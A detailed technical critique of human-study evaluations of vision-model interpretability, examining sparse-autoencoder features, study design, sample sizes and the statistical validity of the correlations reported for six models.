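CLIP reuses its features more than twice as often as ViT-B does. If a model's score is the median over all trials, a feature that matters for 20 images counts 20 times. Colin and colleagues do not say whether they averaged repeated clicks on the same feature before computing the score.

Averaging over trials could give a very different score from averaging over features. Suppose 500 of CLIP's 545 features appear once each and the other 45 share the remaining 1,177 trials, about 26 each. If people score 0.90 on the 45 repeated features and 0.70 on the rest, the average over trials is 0.84, but the average over features is 0.72. ViT-B has only 1.3 trials per feature, so its two averages would usually be much closer. A ranking of these models could therefore depend on which average researchers use.

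Researchers can count trials to estimate how often a user who asks about a decision will see a feature they can understand, or count each feature once to estimate how understandable a model's important features are as a set. They could report both from the same data.

Repeating features also reduces the amount of independent evidence. If answers about the same feature have a correlation of 0.3, the correction used earlier for several answers from one person makes CLIP's 1,677 trials equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, and ViT-B's to about 1,540. These figures assume that every feature in a model recurs equally often. If a few features account for most of CLIP's trials, its effective number is lower.

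### Why the same settings can favour one model

Generating synthetic images with the same settings for every model would give some models better images than others. The procedure that Zimmermann and colleagues used has two critical settings: how many times it changes the pixels, and how strongly it pushes the images for one unit to differ from each other. Earlier researchers had tuned these settings mostly on GoogLeNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues tried other networks, they found that the best values depended on the model and on the unit's position in it, and sometimes differed between two units in the same layer.

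The researchers therefore applied the same criterion to every unit and let the settings vary. They optimized the images for at least 2,500 steps and continued until the gradient stopped shrinking. They also looked for the strongest push for variety at which the images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph did. To find it, they repeatedly multiplied the setting by ten until the images failed this test, then narrowed the value in six further steps.

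This is fairer than using fixed settings, but it equalises only activation. An image can activate a unit strongly and still look like noise to a person. Zimmermann and colleagues left out synthetic images for the vision transformers because the existing procedure produced recognisable ones only when it added large amounts of noise while generating them, which they considered close to a random search. By 2026, Colin and colleagues had used a newer method to show synthetic images for all six of their transformers, but they do not report whether these images were equally informative for each model.

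Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem earlier, because they determine which features there are to explain. All six autoencoders had the same limit on active directions, but they reconstructed 71% of the variance in ViT-S's activations and 90% in SigLIP's.

Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality can't explain why the supervised models scored higher in the pointing task, because those models had the worst reconstruction. They also note that ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly identical reconstruction but different scores, which rules out reconstruction as the only cause. Reconstruction could still contribute, because their argument assumes that poor reconstruction makes features harder to understand, when it could also make them look easier. An autoencoder that misses 28% of the variance may capture the simple, common patterns and leave out the complicated ones, so participants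 never see those.

The published figures are compatible with this. Across the six models, the rank correlation between reconstruction and pointing scores is −0.77 (calculated from those figures), so people tended to do better on models whose autoencoders reconstructed less. With six models this could easily be chance, and how the models were trained could affect both scores. One test would be to retrain the autoencoders, choosing the number of active directions for each model so that they all reconstruct about 80% of the variance, and repeat the pointing task.

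The second check is for stability, because training an autoencoder with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model and counted a feature as stable if the new dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the feature's own. About half of CLIP's and DINOv3's features were stable, compared with 84% of DINOv2's.

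The similarity threshold of 0.5 is lenient because it allows two directions to be 60 degrees apart, although two random directions in a 768-dimensional space would almost never be that close. When Colin and colleagues scored only the stable features, the models' scores changed by at most 3.3 points, and only CLIP and DINOv3, which had been nearly level, swapped places in the ranking. But CLIP's lead over SigLIP shrank from 8.3 points to 2.1, so instability does affect some comparisons between models.

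Removing unstable features also does not show how people would score on the features another seed would have found. Measuring that would require participants to do the task on features from the second dictionary. If half of a model's features change with the seed, this seems worth doing before treating the model's score as a property of the model itself.

### More features or more answers per feature

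With a fixed budget, researchers can test many features with few answers each or few features with many answers each. If $n$ is the number of units, $m$ the number of answers per unit, $\sigma_b$ the standard deviation of the units' true scores and $\sigma_w$ that of single answers about one unit, the variance of the model's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

More answers per unit reduce only the second term. More units reduce both.

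Suppose people score 80% on average in the forced-choice task, and the units' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Leaving aside differences between participants, 2,520 answers give the following precision:

| Units | Answers per unit | Uncertainty of the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 30 | ±3.0 points |
| 252 | 10 | ±2.1 points |
| 2,520 | 1 | ±1.6 points |

The first row is the 2023 design. Even with unlimited answers about the same 84 units, the uncertainty would only fall to ±2.6 points.

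Zimmermann and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to study single units as well as models. In their pilot, members of the laboratory judged units from GoogLeNet and a robust ResNet-50. The two models' scores differed by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between units. They decided that a 10-point difference would matter in practice and calculated that detecting it with 95% probability at a significance level of .01 would take 86 units per model. Thirty answers per unit would keep the standard deviation of each unit's score to about 10 points. Since each participant did 40 trials, 86 units would have required 64.5 people, so they settled on 84 units and 63 people.

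The number of units needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 340 units, and detecting the 3-point difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 takes about 950. The 2023 study could not have tested that many units in each of nine models with 30 answers per unit.

For the six-model comparison, Colin and colleagues chose to test more features rather than collect more answers per feature, citing a pilot on 80 neurons of DINOv2. The average score over all 80 was 0.5555. They then simulated smaller experiments by drawing subsets of these data 200 times. The average had a standard deviation of 0.0057 with 60 neurons, and 0.0376 with all 80 neurons but a single answer for each. They conclude that adding features brings the average close to the reference score faster than adding repetitions does.

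The simulation cannot show this, because the reference score comes from the same 80 neurons. If $S$ is the standard deviation between neurons, and a subset of $n$ neurons comes from a set of $N$ without repeats, its average has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

With $S = 0.098$ and $N = 80$, this comes close to the published values:

| Neurons in the subset | Published | Drawn from 80 without repeats | Drawn from a very large population |
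|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 80 | – | 0 | 0.011 |

At 80 neurons, the third column must be zero because the subset is the whole reference set. The fast convergence is therefore mostly due to larger subsets containing more of that set. As an estimate for a large population of neurons, the average over 60 neurons is about twice as uncertain as the pilot suggests.

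In the simulation, leaving out 20 neurons did almost no harm, while leaving out answers did a lot. Taken at face value, this even supports the opposite design, in which a researcher saves money by dropping neurons. That comparison isn't fair either, because the designs need different numbers of answers. One answer for each of 80 neurons takes 80 answers, while 60 neurons with their full data take at least 600.

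Colin and colleagues also give a better argument for testing many features, and it does not depend on the simulation. The 80 neurons are a sample from a much larger population, and only testing more features brings the estimate closer to the value for that population. The variance formula supports this argument, so testing many features was probably right for comparing models. The drawback is that most features have only one or two clicks, too few to show which ones people understand. The pilot also used neurons from a single model, so it gives little information about how much the scores of autoencoder features vary in the other five models.

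### How much the images and the explainer can matter

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much choices like these can change a score, using language models instead of human observers. They tested features from sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model read up to ten passages that strongly activate a feature and described the feature. Another used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages.

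They varied one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts (the corpus), the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the explanation, the wording of the explanation, and the type of autoencoder. One of their four scores, called simulation, is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On Pythia-160M, its average over roughly 250 features changed as follows:

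| What varied | Average simulation score |
|---|---|
| Corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia, program code) | 0.71, 0.67, 0.66, 0.57 |
| Explainer (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini) | 0.74, 0.75 |
| Random draw (five draws) | 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08, −0.12 |

Switching from general web text to program code lowered the average by 0.14, with the same features and the same explainer. Switching the explainer hardly changed it. The corpus accounts for 23% to 60% of the variation between conditions, depending on the score and the model, while the explainer accounts for 5% to 11% and the type of autoencoder for at most 15%. These figures come from the appendix, and the main text gives slightly different ones. A difference between two autoencoders tested on different corpora could therefore easily be due to the corpora.

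Van der Ben and colleagues point out that some of the corpus effect is legitimate, because a feature that responds to program code may have nothing clear to respond to in an encyclopedia. But scores for individual features also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text.

The average differed between random draws by more than chance would explain, so something else must have changed for many features at once. With 239 features and the spread that van der Ben and colleagues report, chance should move the average by only about 0.02, yet it ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. They suspect that the passages used for scoring caused the differences, because one feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 even though its five explanations were almost identical.

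A stable average can also hide disagreement about individual features. The two explainers gave nearly the same average simulation score, but only 57% of the variance in scores reflected lasting differences between features. This matters little for ranking models, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to pick out the features that people understand best.

These results are a reason to test whether the choice of images affected scores in the six-model study. Human scores may vary less, because a person looking at nine photographs may be less sensitive to the exact selection than a language model reading ten short passages. Colin and colleagues used ImageNet to train the autoencoders, measure importance, explain the features and test the participants. Using the same dataset for every model is consistent, but it may suit the supervised models best, since they learned to classify labelled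 photographs of this kind. The foundation models may have features for things that ImageNet rarely shows.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating part of every evaluation under changed conditions and publishing how well the results agree. In a human experiment, researchers could repeat the test with 200 features from each model, explaining them with the tenth to eighteenth most strongly activating photographs instead of the top nine. A second repetition could draw both the explanations and the query images from a different collection of photographs. If ViT-B still led another model in both repetitions, its lead would be much harder to attribute to the choice of photographs.

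## What the comparison of six vision models shows

Colin and colleagues found that people understood the features of each of the four foundation models less well than those of ViT-B, a supervised model of about the same size. This is the comparison's main result, and the evidence for it is fairly good. They also looked for properties of the models that might explain it, but those analyses have only six data points, one for each model.

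### The scores

Two of the six models are supervised, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with captions. All except ViT-S are about the same size. The table gives each model's median scores, with localizability in percent.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
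| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

Colin and colleagues tested the differences between models with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the scores from all models together and checks whether some models' ranks are higher than chance would explain. The test statistic was 118.4 for localizability, 295.4 for plausibility and 30.3 for agreement, all above 20.5, the threshold for p < .001 with six models. In follow-up tests, the foundation models scored significantly below ViT-B (p < .001).

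These tests treat all responses as independent, although only about 40 people made the clicks for each model. If two clicks by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the correction used earlier cuts the statistic for localizability to about 22, which is still significant at p < .001. The result for agreement is less secure, because if similar dependence tripled the variance, the statistic would fall to about 10 and no longer be significant at the 5% level.

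The models' scores also overlap heavily. The choice of model explains about 7% of the variation in ranks for plausibility, and only about 1% for localizability. Many DINOv2 features are therefore easier to point to than many ViT-B features, even though ViT-B's median is 15 points higher.

### One supervised model of the right size

In the first version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that every foundation model fell below "the supervised baselines that came before". In the revised version, they compared the foundation models only with the supervised model of the same size, and wrote that the foundation models "generally" score lower. The narrower claim fits the data better. On localizability, DINOv3 and CLIP are only 0.7 and 0.6 points below ViT-S, well within the uncertainty of about 2 points estimated earlier, though ViT-S leads them more clearly in the description task.

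However, the narrower claim depends on a single supervised model. If another ViT-B, trained with labels but with different settings, had scored 80% on localizability, DINOv3 and CLIP would have matched it. Such differences are possible. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* compares two versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The version with more extensive training is more accurate, and the example images for each of its neurons are more similar to one another. The study uses this similarity as a computed measure of clarity. Nobody has compared several supervised ViT-B models in the pointing task.

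Colin and colleagues point out that the gap appears in foundation models trained with and without captions, so neither training method can be the sole cause. They suggest that general pre-training may produce "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people. It is also possible that training with labels makes features unusually easy to understand, because it trains a model to separate categories that people have named. The six scores fit both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers could continue training a foundation model on ImageNet's labels and test whether people then understand its features better.

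### The reported correlations

To find out what might explain the interpretability scores, Colin and colleagues correlated each one with a range of other measurements across the six models. Three of these measure a model's capability at classifying ImageNet pictures, segmentation (assigning every pixel to a category) and perceptual grouping (telling which parts of an image belong to the same object). Another, locality, measures how much a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image.

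The others measure similarity to human vision. One measures whether the model relies on the same regions of an image as people do. The rest use an odd-one-out task, in which people see three images and pick the one least like the other two. In a coarse comparison, the images might show a buffalo, a spider and grass. A fine comparison involves distinctions within a category, such as between two species of butterfly. The alignment score is the share of these choices that the model's representation reproduces, and random guessing would score 33%.

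| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Relying on the same regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS dataset) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Coarse similarity (Levels dataset) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
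| Fine similarity (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity (Levels dataset) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |

An asterisk marks a published p-value below .05. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "largely orthogonal" to capability, and that locality and coarse similarity predict interpretability.

### What six data points can show

The paper describes these figures as Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures and ignore the size of the differences. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, then for six models without ties

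$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d_i^2}{35}$$

With six models, the highest possible values of Spearman's rank correlation are 1, 0.943, 0.886, 0.829 and 0.771. If two measures are unrelated, all 720 possible orders of the models are equally likely. Of these, 24 (3.3%) give a coefficient of at least 0.886 in absolute value, and 42 (5.8%) give at least 0.829. The coefficient must therefore reach 0.886 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

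Several published coefficients, including 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, are impossible for a Spearman correlation across six models without ties. Ties make other values possible, but they don't explain these. No two models tie on localizability or plausibility, so the correlation between locality and plausibility could be 0.99 only if exactly two models tied on locality. In that case, the correlation between locality and localizability could be 0.90 or 0.93, but not 0.91.

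The figures are probably Pearson correlations, which do use the size of the differences. In their conference abstract, Colin and colleagues publish each model's ImageNet accuracy and its alignment with human similarity judgements, so several coefficients can be recalculated:

| Measures compared | Published | Pearson | Spearman | Exact p for Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability and plausibility | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.89 | .03 |
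| Localizability and agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | .06 |
| Plausibility and agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | .18 |
| Localizability and classification | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.75 | .11 |
| Plausibility and classification | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.72 | .12 |
| Localizability and THINGS | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | .10 |
| Plausibility and THINGS | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | .10 |
| Agreement and THINGS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.31 | .56 |

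The Pearson column matches the published values to within 0.01, except in the last row. The published coefficient there is 0.85, the same as for plausibility. The two Levels coefficients for coarse similarity (0.60) are also identical, so somebody may have copied the plausibility results by mistake. If so, there is little evidence that coarse similarity predicts agreement.

With true Spearman coefficients, the correlations between coarse similarity and the other two scores are no longer significant. Only the correlation between localizability and plausibility is significant at the 5% level, and it would not be if DINOv3's localizability were rounded from 79.6 to 80. The first version of the paper gave the rounded score, which put DINOv3 ahead of CLIP (79.7), while the later figure puts it behind. Using the rounded score would lower the correlation from 0.886 to 0.829 and raise the p-value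 from .033 to .058.

The number of tests is also a problem. The paper contains 33 correlations between a property and an interpretability score, including those for two additional properties in the appendix. If no property were related to any score, about two correlations would still have p < .05 by chance. Seven did, so chance alone probably doesn't explain all of them, though the tests are not independent. A strict correction for the number of tests would require p < .0015, and only the correlation between locality and plausibility meets that threshold.

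### Capability and interpretability

Six models are too few to show that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The published correlation between localizability and classification is −0.48, and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.93 to 0.54. The data are therefore compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate positive one. All six coefficients for classification and segmentation are negative, which leans towards a trade-off, but none is significant. Colin and colleagues list the low statistical power of six models as a limitation, but still state in the abstract that the gap "is not a capability tradeoff".

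The models' ImageNet accuracy also varies little, from 78.2% to 84.0%, which makes a relationship harder to detect. CLIP scores 78.2%, the same as ViT-S and slightly less than ViT-B, although the paper says the foundation models lead on this test.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 have almost the same accuracy (84.0% and 83.9%), but their localizability differs by 8.6 points. Capability therefore doesn't determine interpretability, although the two could still be correlated across many models.

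In a much larger comparison in 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to have lower interpretability scores. They ran their automated forced-choice task, in which a program replaces the participants, on more than 70 million units in 835 models. An earlier version of the study, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives a Pearson correlation of −0.50 in the text and −0.54 in a chart. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of six models would produce a significant result only about one time in six.

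For single units, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. But the program measures performance on the forced-choice task and shares that task's weaknesses. It can also succeed by elimination, because it compares the query images with the weakly activating references too. And because it tests single neurons, accurate models might score lower only because they mix more features in each neuron. The negative correlation might disappear with features from sparse autoencoders and a task that can't be solved by elimination. Colin and colleagues used both, but their six models are too few to show whether it does.

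In both human studies, more capable models weren't reliably easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues suspected in 2023 that the pursuit of accuracy had made modern models less interpretable, whereas the 2026 paper rejects such a trade-off. Neither study tested enough models to settle whether it exists.

The two studies also found different amounts of variation between models. All nine models scored about 80% in the 2023 study, while the medians in the 2026 study range from 71% to 86%. The newer study used a different task, a different type of unit and different models, and any of these changes may explain the larger differences.

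The automated study adds some evidence on supervised and foundation models, because it ranks both a supervised and a CLIP version of two architectures. The CLIP version of ViT-B/32 ranks below the supervised one, as in the 2026 results, but the CLIP version of ResNet-50 ranks above the supervised one. This suggests that CLIP training doesn't always make a model harder to understand, at least for single neurons.

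### Similarity to human judgements

The proposed explanation for the link with coarse similarity is plausible. If a model groups buffaloes with spiders rather than with other large animals, its features may not match the categories people use, and nine example images will be hard to make sense of even if the model gets fine distinctions right.

The lack of a correlation with fine similarity is weak evidence for that second claim. The six models all score between 83.5% and 87.8% on NIGHTS, which leaves little variation for interpretability to correlate with. On THINGS, their scores vary more widely, from 40.8% to 50.7%.

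Individual models also fit the pattern less well than the coefficient of 0.84 suggests. CLIP has the highest coarse similarity (50.7%) and DINOv3 one of the lowest (43.3%), but people pointed to the two models' features almost equally well. ViT-B has nearly the same coarse similarity as CLIP but scores 6.3 points higher on localizability. Without ViT-B, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.77 and is no longer significant.

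Many other properties could produce correlations this strong. If we label each supervised model 1 and each foundation model 0, the label has a correlation of 0.69 with localizability, 0.87 with plausibility and 0.94 with agreement. Any property that separates the two supervised models from the other four will therefore seem to predict interpretability, whether or not it has any effect. Colin and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that locality and coarse similarity may vary together across models.

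### Locality and the heatmaps

Locality has the strongest correlations with interpretability. Colin and colleagues measure it with the Hoyer index. If $x$ contains the values of a heatmap with $n$ pixels, then

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if only one pixel is active. It is about 0.68 for a feature that is equally active across a tenth of the image and absent elsewhere, and about 0.29 for one that covers half of the image. A model's locality is the average index over its features and each feature's nine most strongly activating images.

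People find focal features easier to understand, probably because they can see where to look when a heatmap has one bright spot, such as on a dog's eye. When the heatmap is bright over half the picture, they have to guess what the bright areas have in common.

But the same method, RISE, is used to measure locality, explain the feature and score the click. Participants see the same nine heatmaps that determine a feature's locality. If RISE produces noisy heatmaps for one model, the model will seem less local, its explanations will be less clear, and correct clicks may receive low scores. Locality and localizability would then be correlated even if that model's features were in fact as local and understandable as those of other models.

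The Hoyer index also depends on the background of a heatmap. In the earlier example of a feature in one of 49 cells, RISE gives that cell a value of 1 and all the others about 0.5. The index is only 0.01, although the feature is as focal as the grid allows. Subtracting the background raises the index to 0.86. Differences in locality between models may therefore partly reflect how clearly their features stand out in RISE heatmaps, rather than how much of the image the features occupy.

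Colin and colleagues reply that the description task shows the same pattern, although participants write instead of clicking and the scoring is different. They consider it unlikely that two such different tasks would agree by coincidence. This is a good argument that click scoring alone doesn't create the link. The scoring formula can't easily explain the link either, since random clicks score lower on focal features.

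The description task still depends on RISE, because participants see the same heatmaps and the crops used to score plausibility are centred on their brightest points. The crops probably matter little, since scoring with full images hardly changes the ranking. Agreement is the most independent score because it is calculated without heatmaps or images. It also has the weakest correlation with locality, 0.82 (p = .048), and even that correlation could exist because clearer heatmaps help people write similar descriptions. The reply therefore doesn't establish whether people understand local features better or just understand clearer heatmaps better.

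In an appendix, Colin and colleagues again use RISE heatmaps, but measure locality by how well each heatmap compresses as an image file. Active pixels that form one block compress better than scattered ones. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to score higher, but the correlation was significant only for agreement. They note that the measure captures locality only in part, because a completely uniform heatmap also compresses well.

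Colin and colleagues call DINOv3 an encouraging exception because its training explicitly promotes local features and it scores well above DINOv2 on localizability. But the two models have almost the same plausibility (0.260 for DINOv3 and 0.259 for DINOv2). The published Pearson correlation between locality and plausibility is 0.99, so their locality must also be similar. The published figures imply that they differ in locality by less than one standard deviation of the six models' values, but in localizability by 1.6 standard deviations. Greater locality can therefore explain only part of DINOv3's lead in localizability, unless the published coefficient is wrong.

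The 2023 forced-choice data don't support a general link between locality and interpretability, since units with more concentrated activity were no easier to understand. But Zimmermann and colleagues tested neurons and didn't ask participants to locate anything, so locality might still help people point to a feature.

Colin and colleagues could run a similar check on their own data by examining whether people do better on the more local features within each model. They tested almost 5,900 features, so this would avoid relying on only six data points, and it would hold the model's training constant. They could also measure locality directly from each feature's activation in every image patch, without RISE. To find out whether locality itself makes a difference, researchers would need to train the same model with and without an objective that promotes it. Colin and colleagues wrote in the first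 version of the paper that locality and coarse similarity can close the gap between foundation and supervised models, but weakened this to "might" in the revised version.

### The conference abstract and further tests

The abstract by Colin and colleagues for the 2026 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience reports the same pointing task as the full paper, with the same six models, the same test statistic of 118.4 and essentially the same scores, so it is not an independent replication. It describes coarse similarity as the best predictor of interpretability, but it doesn't examine locality, which has the stronger correlations in the full paper.

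No independent replication or published critique seems to have appeared by early October 2026. A larger study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.5 between capability and interpretability. Such a study would be affordable. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 people $2.95 each, or roughly $1,300 for six models. At the same rate, 29 models would cost about $6,300 in participant payments, plus platform fees and the computing needed to train a sparse autoencoder for each model.
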